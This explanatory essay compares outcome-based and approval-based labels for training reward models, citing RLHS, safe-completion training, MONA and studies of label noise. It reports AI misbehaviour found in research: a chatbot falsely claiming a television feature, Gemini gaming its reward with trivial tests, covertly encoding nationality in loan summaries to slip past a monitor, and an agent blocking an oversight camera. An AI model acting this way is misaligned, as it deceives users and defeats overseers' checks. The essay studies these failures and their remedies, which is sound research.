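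Ng and colleagues tested a way of finding such cases. They ran the model with two versions of its instructions and asked people to label only the pairs where the two answers differed or the model's confidence was low. The model labelled the rest. People labelled between 1,054 and 1,362 pairs in each area instead of about 4,000, and accuracy was 89.2% in traffic, 89.8% in construction and 89.6% in warehouses. This was within a percentage point of full labelling in traffic and construction, and six points better in warehouses.

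## Should reward models score outcomes or immediate approval?

As in Constitutional AI, a reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the gap between the scores sets the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer w to answer l:

P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(w) − r(l)))

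This is the Bradley–Terry model, and scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training minimises the average of −log P over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones. A chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning to give answers that maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to question x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training, and β sets the cost of drifting away from the original behaviour.

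Each comparison is a judged label, and raters typically make it as soon as they have read the answers, before anyone has acted on the advice. If a chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, the customer may be delighted until the television arrives. Training the chatbot on that first reaction rewards the false claim.

### Rating a purchase before and after it arrives

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed asking for the rating later. They define the utility of a conversation by what happens to the user once it has ended, at time T:

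U = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], over all times t after T

Here r(t) is the benefit to the user at time t, γ is a number below 1 that gives later benefits less weight, and E is the average over possible futures. The foresight value is a similar sum over the futures the user imagines. The hindsight value adds up the benefits the user has already received. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the user imagines, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user gets.

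In one simulated conversation, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its description doesn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said B had 8K, and the customer bought it. One trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to this customer, and B turns out to be an ordinary set worth $800.

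| | Customer buys B | Customer buys C |
|---|---|---|
| Net value the customer expects | 2,000 − 1,010 = $990 | 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 |
| Net value the customer receives | 800 − 1,010 = −$210 | 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 |

If the customer chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point of score for every $200, the probability of preferring the misleading chatbot is 89% before delivery and 2% afterwards, so the label reverses even though the conversations are the same.

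Liang and colleagues also proved that such comparisons become more accurate with more hindsight. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two chatbots' utilities is off by at most γᴺ⁺¹R / (1 − γ), where R is the range of possible benefits at each step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that people can accurately value what they have already received.

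### What hindsight feedback changed

Liang and colleagues simulated customers because waiting for real ones to regret their purchases would be slow and ethically awkward. In their three settings, a chatbot advises on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each setting has ten kinds of item, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each item has a price and eight features. A description can present each feature as good or bad, or omit it, so a television has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions before counting its price.

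Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played a customer talking to two stores' chatbots and picked the store with the more satisfactory service. Under immediate feedback, it based this choice only on the conversations. For partial hindsight, the model also chose what to buy and learned whether the item met its requirement before comparing the stores.

The table compares results from two methods of training the shopping chatbot, a version of Llama-2-7B. PPO generates new answers during training and scores them with a reward model, while DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

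| Method | Feedback | Customer's rating (rescaled) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced chatbots that customers rated almost perfectly but that left them worse off. PPO did more damage than DPO, which fits the idea that optimising a bad target more strongly makes the result worse. The simulation of outcomes didn't have to be very good, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated them.

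The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios and let them question a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep the item or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
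|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set. It was also easy to check whether an item met the requirement, while advice about a career or an illness is rarely that easy to check.

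Liang and colleagues used three benchmarks of truthfulness and trustworthiness to test whether the benefit carried over to other tasks. They show the TruthfulQA results in a chart and give numbers for HaluEval and TrustLLM. Higher scores are better except where marked otherwise in the table.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting false answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
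| HaluEval: spotting false statements in dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval: spotting false statements in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM: accuracy on four tests of made-up facts | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM: answers that shift with the user's preferences (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM: refusing to disclose private email addresses | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

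Hindsight feedback did best in every row, on tasks unrelated to buying televisions. On HaluEval it beat the original model by only 0.01 to 0.04, so much of its lead over immediate feedback comes from immediate feedback making the model worse. Its gains over the original model were larger on made-up facts and email addresses. This is fairly good evidence that a target closer to the real consequence generalises better, because the two kinds of training differed mainly in what the rater knew. But the comparison is between two judged labels and doesn't include category labels.

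Partial hindsight can also miss the harm done when a chatbot leaves out a better option. In another conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. The customer then learned that the racks adjusted and had no complaint, because nothing revealed that B would have saved $180. This is the selective labels problem from the section on measured outcomes, since the record contains only the option that somebody chose.

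### Grading answers by the harm they could do

Developers long treated chatbot requests that could lead to harm as a classification problem. The chatbot fully answered requests that were allowed and refused the rest. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this went wrong for o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse disallowed requests. When asked for the technical details of igniting a firework compound, o3 supplied them if the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused when the request opened more suspiciously, even though the details would have had the same effect on anyone who used them.

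OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, scores the answer instead of sorting the request. One reward model rates the answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and another rates its safety s from 0 to 1, with lower ratings for more severe violations. The reward is the product:

reward = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. A detailed working guide might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Adding slightly too much detail might raise h to 0.8 but lower s to 0.6, reducing the reward to 0.48. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

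The safety rating is partly a consequence label. OpenAI changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Categories still matter, because each request's category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, determines which written policy applies.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to requests about illicit behaviour, drawn from a sample of 2,000. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the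 rest as ties. The safe-completion model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower.

An automatic grader found the two models equally safe on a separate set of 620 requests related to biological weapons, some of which were harmless. The safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

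A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the automatic helpfulness scale, so some of the improvement on that scale follows from its definition. The human reviewers' preference is more convincing. But the new training changed three things at once: it judged answers instead of requests, graded severity and rewarded safe alternatives. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of grading by severity. The researchers also didn't hold out a category of harm, so the result is only weak evidence about novel cases.

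OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biological requests as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this gap is weaker evidence for the method than the matched pair.

### Good outcomes by bad means

A better-informed rating doesn't help much if the system can change what the rater sees. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied hacks that take several steps, where an early action does no obvious harm but sets up a large reward later.

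In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem, and the program's reward depended on how many of them it passed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had learned to influence this measurement by writing correct but very easy tests, in which every answer was the same, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. The program scored very well on these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones.

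Another experiment shows that accurate measurement isn't enough. Gemini had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

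Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality covertly through its tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor almost never penalized the model. The model was rewarded for matching the recorded outcomes, and its decisions matched them better than any decision made without nationality could.

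A car that loses reward for every recorded dent might learn to avoid road hazards such as barrels, or it might learn to hit them with a part of the bumper that has no sensor.

### Rewarding steps by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier actions. An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise

r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

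so it can profit from an action that sets up a later hack. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent maximises only

r(now) + approval(now)

where the approval is a supervisor's prediction of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the supervisor can see at each step why the step is a good idea.

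In the loan task, the first step's reward was the monitor's verdict. Hiding nationality in the tone earned no reward at that step, and its benefit at the second step no longer counted towards the first step's reward. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as cash flow allowed, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect them. In the programming task, the model passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better programs. The rewards at each step were the same for both methods, so the difference came from how training used them.

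In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera is supposed to end the game after one box. If the intended route takes 10 steps, the agent earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 25 steps, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an ordinary agent has an incentive to block the camera. A MONA agent loses 0.01 for moving a box in front of the camera and gets no approval for it.

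*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the Camera Dropbox experiment, ordinary training ended with hacks in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. That version used perfect approval, calculated from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval from two small classifiers, one trained to predict good behaviour and the other to predict hacking. The best run had no hacks, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have needed more training. It is still unclear from these runs whether a learned supervisor can be both safe and useful.

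MONA rules out the hindsight feedback that RLHS uses, and Farquhar and colleagues respond to RLHS directly. They describe it as a proposal for dealing with sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a chatbot can do it in a single reply. But they object that letting approval depend on outcomes brings back multi-step hacks. They argue that for future superhuman models, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other methods.

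An experiment on the loan task tested this. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision on each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval for that rewrite. The model being trained had no future reward to plan for, but it still learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the application's tone, because the frozen copy used that hint in its decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, supervisors approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. Having supervisors predict how useful an action will be to the agent is nearly as safe. A simulation in which the supervisor completes the task is riskier, because the agent can nudge the supervisor into completing a hack without noticing. Letting the agent finish the task in a simulation is riskier still, and scoring its real outcomes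 is ordinary reinforcement learning. RLHS resembles the simulation with a supervisor, since a simulated customer finishes the task by buying something.

The safer methods can keep an agent from learning good strategies that its supervisor doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A supervisor would not have approved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

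The evidence favours hindsight for a shopping chatbot, where the main danger is a false claim and a buyer can check the product. Foresight looks better for an agent that takes many steps and can alter the records people use to judge it.

### Outcomes and steps

Researchers working on reasoning models face a related choice between outcome supervision, which rewards the final answer, and process supervision, which rewards each step. Outcome supervision works well when a program can check the answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to such checks, but notes that they are hard to write for customer service, teaching or safety-critical decisions.

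Process labels often come from outcomes. A common way to score a step is to let the model finish the problem from there several times and count the correct answers. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This saves paying people to read every line, but a mistaken step will score well if the model usually recovers from it. It also uses the outcome information that MONA excludes.

Scoring each step does not by itself prevent hacking. The ordinary agents in the programming and loan experiments also received a reward for each step, and they learned to hack because later rewards still counted towards earlier steps.

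Kim and colleagues question whether immediate approval ignores outcomes. They argue that people judging a half-finished solution imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the solver could have done instead. Their training method therefore assumes that preferences reflect regret, the gap between the best available choice and the one made. They report better results on mathematics and human preference benchmarks.

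If that is right, immediate approval is already a kind of consequence label, based on the rater's forecast. In the television example, the problem is then that the forecast came from the chatbot. Hindsight feedback replaces the forecast with an outcome, while MONA is meant to use a forecast from a supervisor whom the agent has less opportunity to mislead. Even under MONA, though, an agent has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is.

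A reward can also combine approval and outcomes. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on 350 comparisons of simulated robot routes, with reasons such as "safe clearance". Adding its scores to a reward for reaching the goal without a collision raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The study used one simple simulator and four test scenes, but it suggests that adding approval can improve an outcome reward.

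### Predicting harm and searching for a low score

A reward model can predict people's choices very accurately and still be dangerous to optimise. Bakshi and Bose (2026) demonstrated this in *Goodhart in the Planner* with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. The robot's starting policy, which imitated demonstrations, opened the drawer every time. At each moment, a planner made 256 random variations of that policy's plan, scored them with a reward model and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A gentle search weighted the plans fairly evenly, while a hard search gave most of the weight to the best-scoring plans.

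The table gives the true return, a measure of how well the robot really did. The imitation policy alone scored 898.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy on comparisons not used in training | Return, gentle search | Return, hard search | Drawer opened, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 human comparisons | 97% | 851 | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| 500 simulated comparisons | 88% | 707 | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| The true reward | – | – | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

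The most accurate reward model gave the worst result. Under hard search, the robot pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the simulated comparisons, it sometimes left its hand in a corner that the reward model rated highly but that never appeared in the training data.

The results with human labels are partly explained by the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person labelling them found too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 by the true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they ranked only the pairs that the person had decided, it never opened it. Obvious cases are enough for high accuracy, but a planner has to make finer distinctions to choose among 256 similar plans.

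The paper also proves how much a search can magnify errors. Suppose the planner divides its weight equally among the best-scoring k of N plans, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across all N. The predicted gain from the search can differ from the true gain by as much as

σ × √(N/k − 1)

If the planner uses all 256 plans equally, the limit is zero, because the planner isn't selecting anything. If it uses the best 64, the limit is about 1.7σ, and if it uses only the best one, the limit is about 16σ. The same errors in a reward model can therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on how selective the planner is.

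Training a model to predict a label such as "would damage the vehicle" is fairly safe if the model's output affects neither which cases it receives nor how people record the results. A network that ranks stored X-rays by expected pain meets these conditions because its scores can't change the X-rays. A warning light for road hazards nearly meets them. The risk grows when a car uses the hazard network to choose among hundreds of paths, since the path with the lowest predicted damage may be the one where the network mistakes a mattress for a shadow. It grows further if the car trains on its own damage reports, because it can then learn to influence the reports as well as exploit existing errors.

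Training on category labels doesn't prevent search from exploiting the classifier's errors. A planner that avoids anything the classifier labels "barrel" will tend to favour paths on which the classifier misses the barrel.

Harder search sometimes helps. When the arm had to open a window instead of a drawer, harder search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of comparisons. With 2,000 simulated comparisons instead of 500, harder search also became safe for the drawer task, but not for a task that involved sliding a plate.

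Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons didn't show which tasks were safe. The reward model trained on 500 drawer comparisons was 88% accurate, yet its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. Bakshi and Bose therefore recommend testing a reward model on the plans that the search produces. They also trained on such plans. When half of the 500 simulated comparisons came from the planner's own attempts, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also trained five reward models and marked down plans on which the five disagreed, the return reached 975, higher than the imitation policy's return without search.

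## Does label noise cancel the advantage?

The usual objection to consequence labels is that people agree more readily on what an object is than on what it would do, and the extra label noise could outweigh the benefit of the better target. For example, ten people who look at a photograph of a closed plastic bag will probably all label it "bag". If they are asked whether it would damage a car, their labels will differ because some will imagine rubble inside and others leaves.

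### How far people agree about harm

A simple percentage can overstate agreement. Two people who each call 95% of objects harmless, choosing at random, will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Krippendorff's alpha works the same way but allows more than two raters. On a severity scale, it can also count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

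The fairest test has the same people label the same items by category and by consequence. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) did this in *DisaBench* with 175 prompts that might lead a chatbot to harm disabled people. Four annotators with experience of disability rated every prompt. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.858 on the type of disability, 0.632 on how harmful the prompt was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 on three more specific scales of severity.

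In *The Body as Status* (Curry, Chu and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts watched 2,210 fitness videos from TikTok. Two experts sorted each video by theme, such as dieting or steroids, and rated its likely harm to a young man's body image from 1 to 5. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main theme, but the intraclass correlation for harm, a comparable measure, was only 0.413. About 69% of the paired harm ratings were within one point of each other, compared with the 52% expected if ratings were drawn evenly at random. The comparison favours the themes, because the experts discussed disputed cases before the researchers calculated kappa, and the paper describes no such discussion of the harm ratings.

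Road scenes show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.927 on whether a stop sign was present, 0.688 on traffic density and 0.325 on visibility at the junction. Rating visibility takes a similar kind of judgement to rating a consequence, although visibility isn't one itself.

The pattern can disappear when the harm is already on record. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled 50 records of AI agents behaving unsafely. They matched the final, audited labels 84.7% of the time for the harm that followed, 84.7% for the source of the risk and 67.3% for what the agent did wrong. People can also agree that something is harmful without agreeing on its category. In *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of YouTube videos, a video that most judges called harmful got a category label only if they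 also agreed on the type of harm.

The objection is largely right about predicted harm, though the disagreement is often moderate. In *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026), three people watched clips, mostly of road accidents, and decided at 820 moments whether a warning was due. Any two agreed 81.9% of the time, and their agreement on a five-level risk rating, measured by alpha, was 0.75. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) asked three annotators to list the acceptable actions in a driving scene. Their lists differed for 21% of all scenes and 36% of those with road hazards, where continuing cautiously in the lane, steering around the hazard and stopping could all be reasonable. This measure was strict because a single extra action counted as a disagreement.

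### What random errors cost

Let η(x) be the true probability of harm for cases that look like x. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analysed what happens when a harmful case gets the label "harmless" with probability ρ₊ and a harmless case gets the label "harmful" with probability ρ₋. Among cases that look like x, the share with the label "harmful" is then

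η̃(x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η(x)

If both kinds of error have the same rate r, the chance that a case is labelled "harmful" becomes r + (1 − 2r) η(x), where η(x) is its true chance of harm. Suppose r is 30%. Cases with an 80% chance of harm are labelled "harmful" 62% of the time, those with a 20% chance 38% of the time, and those with a 50% chance still 50% of the time. Given enough data, a learner that flags every case with more than a 50% chance of being labelled "harmful" will therefore flag the same cases as it would with perfect labels.

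Learning from noisy labels does take more data. The noise shrinks the gap between the 80% cases and the 20% cases from 60 percentage points to 24, or 0.4 times its original size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, if a fraction r of the labels is flipped, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2r)².

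| Share of labels flipped at random | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

These figures are a rule of thumb. They match the bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved on a learner's error. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), but it describes the worst case. On one artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

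Random label noise leaves the decision boundary unchanged only if the boundary is at 50%. A car should probably brake for an object with a 10% chance of doing serious damage. With a flip rate r of 30%, such objects are labelled "harmful" 34% of the time, and perfectly safe ones 30% of the time. A model that has learned these rates will never estimate the risk at much below 30%, so a car that brakes at 10% would brake for everything. The developer has to move the threshold to 34%, which requires an estimate of r.

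The errors must also be unrelated to how a case looks, although they can depend on whether it is harmful. If most people mistake full bags for empty ones, most labels for those bags will be "harmless", and collecting more labels of the same kind will reinforce the mistake.

### Errors that lean one way

Judgements of harm often err in a consistent direction. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* compared the original ratings of 47 hospital medication errors with those of a panel of seven experts. The panel reached near-complete consensus on 42 of the errors but agreed with the original ratings on only 25. Where the ratings differed, the panel's were usually higher. Training on the original ratings would teach a model to underestimate harm.

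Suppose labellers miss 40% of harmful cases and wrongly mark 5% of harmless ones as harmful. The share of "harmful" labels is then 0.05 + 0.55η(x), which passes one half only when

η(x) > 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

A learner trained on these labels flags only cases with more than an 82% chance of harm. It will not flag an object with a 75% chance of damaging the car, because such objects get the label "harmful" only 46% of the time. More data will make the learner more confident in this rule but will not move the threshold closer to 50%.

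Natarajan and colleagues proved that a correction exists. The learner should flag a case when the predicted share of "harmful" labels passes

(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋) / 2 = (1 − 0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.325

because a case with a true 50% chance of harm gets that label 32.5% of the time. The same correction can go into training, by giving errors on cases labelled "harmful" about twice the weight of errors on cases labelled "harmless". A developer could estimate the two error rates by having experts relabel a sample, much as the potassium panel did.

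### When harm is rare

Most objects on a road are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can fill much of the "harmful" class with harmless objects. If 500 of 10,000 objects are harmful and labellers catch them all, a false-alarm rate of 2% still mislabels 190 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The "harmful" class then has 690 members, 28% of which are harmless.

| Share of objects that are harmful | Correct "harmful" labels | Wrong "harmful" labels | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong |
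|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |

If labellers also miss 40% of the harmful objects, the wrong share in the middle row rises to 39%. The same problem arises when people confuse rare categories with common ones, but they seldom make mistakes such as labelling a bag as a barrel.

*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, a study of medical records, shows how a high percentage of overall agreement can hide poor agreement on which cases involved harm. Pairs of doctors agreed on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, yet kappa was only 0.12. If both doctors in a pair reported harm equally often, these figures imply that when one saw harm, the other agreed only about one time in six.

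### Judging facts and judging rules

Measures of agreement favour category labels because they show whether people give the same answer, not whether the answer is useful. Ten people can agree that an object is a bag, but if the car's software then looks up "bag" in its table and finds "harmless", it will be wrong about every bag of rubble. The noise in consequence labels should therefore be compared with the combined error from labelling the category and looking up its consequence.

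Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote a rule for each of four settings, and each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, an apartment building bars dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking, and a school bars meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food or too little fruit and vegetables. The other two rules covered office clothing and comments in an online forum.

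Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. For every item, 20 people answered factual questions about the three features without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any question, and called the results descriptive labels. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. The researchers called these judgments normative labels. The study recruited 3,373 people, including those in a third condition.

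The descriptive method produced more violations in all four settings, even though the rules depended only on the listed features and both methods should have given the same labels. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two sets of labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

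Vague features can't explain the gap, because "large" is equally vague in both conditions. The gap remained in the third condition, where people were told the purpose of the factual questions, for instance that the meals should be healthy. It also made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons, or whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could hurt someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes a picture.

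They then trained the same kind of network on each set of labels, using an image model for three settings and a language model for the comments. Every network predicted the three features as well as the violation. They compared the predictions on new items with people's direct judgements of whether each item broke the rule. The networks trained on descriptive labels were less accurate in all four settings and wrongly predicted more violations, although the loss of accuracy for comments was not significant in every test.

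On average, switching from normative to descriptive labels hurt performance as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger language model raised it by only 2.12%.

The two equivalents fit the formula for random noise quite well, since noise of 20% to 40% should waste 64% to 96% of the labels. Descriptive labels are worse than randomly noisy ones in one respect, because their errors lean towards "violation" and a developer can't fix that by collecting more labels.

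I think this is the best answer to the noise objection. The descriptive method resembles the category route, in which people record listed facts and a table turns them into a verdict. The descriptive questions look easier and more objective, but they produced a worse training target than asking people directly for the judgement. A developer who wants a model to judge harm should therefore ask labellers about harm, rather than infer the answer from facts that seem safer to ask about.

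However, the study doesn't test consequence labels, because its normative labels record whether a dog breaks the building's rule, and a large, calm dog breaks it without hurting anyone. The networks trained on normative labels also had an advantage, because their training labels and the test answers came from the same question. The result therefore supports matching the training question to the intended use. Every test item involved the same rule and the same three features as the training items, so the study doesn't show how well networks trained on either kind of label handle new cases.

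### Asking more people

The simplest remedy for random errors is to have several people label each item and take the majority view. If each person is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time and a majority of five 16.3%. By the formula above, a developer who collects one label per item at this error rate needs 6.25 times as many labels as with perfect labelling. With three people per item, the developer needs only 3.1 times as many items but 9.3 times as many labels, and with five people, 11 times as many labels. So if photographs are plentiful and labellers are expensive, labelling more photographs once each is the better use of money.

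*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from data on emotions in conversation. For predicting how people would vote, a second extra label on the same item helped less than half as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. But the value of relabelling depends on the alternative. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods that relabelled the same text several times tended to beat methods that relied on the single annotator rated best.

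Repeat labels are most valuable where harm is rare, and they needn't cover every object. In the example with 690 "harmful" labels, a developer could get two more opinions on each of those 690 objects and keep a "harmful" label only if at least one of the two agreed. That takes 1,380 extra labels instead of the 20,000 needed to recheck all the objects, and it would cut the 190 false alarms to about eight if people's errors are independent.

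A majority vote does little to correct errors that lean one way. If three annotators each miss 40% of harmful cases independently, their majority vote still misses 35%, and if they all miss the same cases, voting doesn't help at all. Differences in strictness are easier to correct. In *DisaBench*, the annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Subtracting each annotator's average rating would remove much of that difference. But Kim and colleagues also noticed that annotators gave their highest ratings to the harms closest to their own disability, and subtracting averages wouldn't remove that pattern. Some of that disagreement may reflect knowledge that the other annotators lacked, which a majority vote would discard.

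### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label keeps the split instead of settling it. If three in ten people call a bag harmful, the training label is 0.3, and the loss for a prediction p is

−[0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.3. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority votes on three datasets covering logical inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft labels were at least as accurate on each of them, and the models' predictions were 32% closer to the real spread of people's answers, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The models were also more often unsure about the same items as people were.

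Soft labels need enough votes to be reliable. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that when each image had only a few votes, training on the individual votes worked better than training on their average. With the full set of votes, the two methods did equally well. Balagopalan and colleagues also used each person's answer as a separate label in training.

None of these experiments used predictions of damage, and soft labels can be misleading for such predictions. Suppose ten people all correctly believe that a closed bag has a 10% chance of holding rubble. If they are asked whether the bag is harmful, all ten will sensibly answer no, and the soft label will be 0 instead of 0.1. The soft label gives the share of people who expect harm, not the probability of harm that a car needs.

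### Splitting the question

The developer can ask labellers for a probability. A labeller might give the bag a 10% chance of doing damage and separately estimate the repair bill if it does. A single rating such as "moderately harmful" would mix the two judgements, so two people could choose it for opposite reasons. SafetyAnalyst, the classifier that predicts the effects of a chatbot's answers, also rates likelihood and severity separately.

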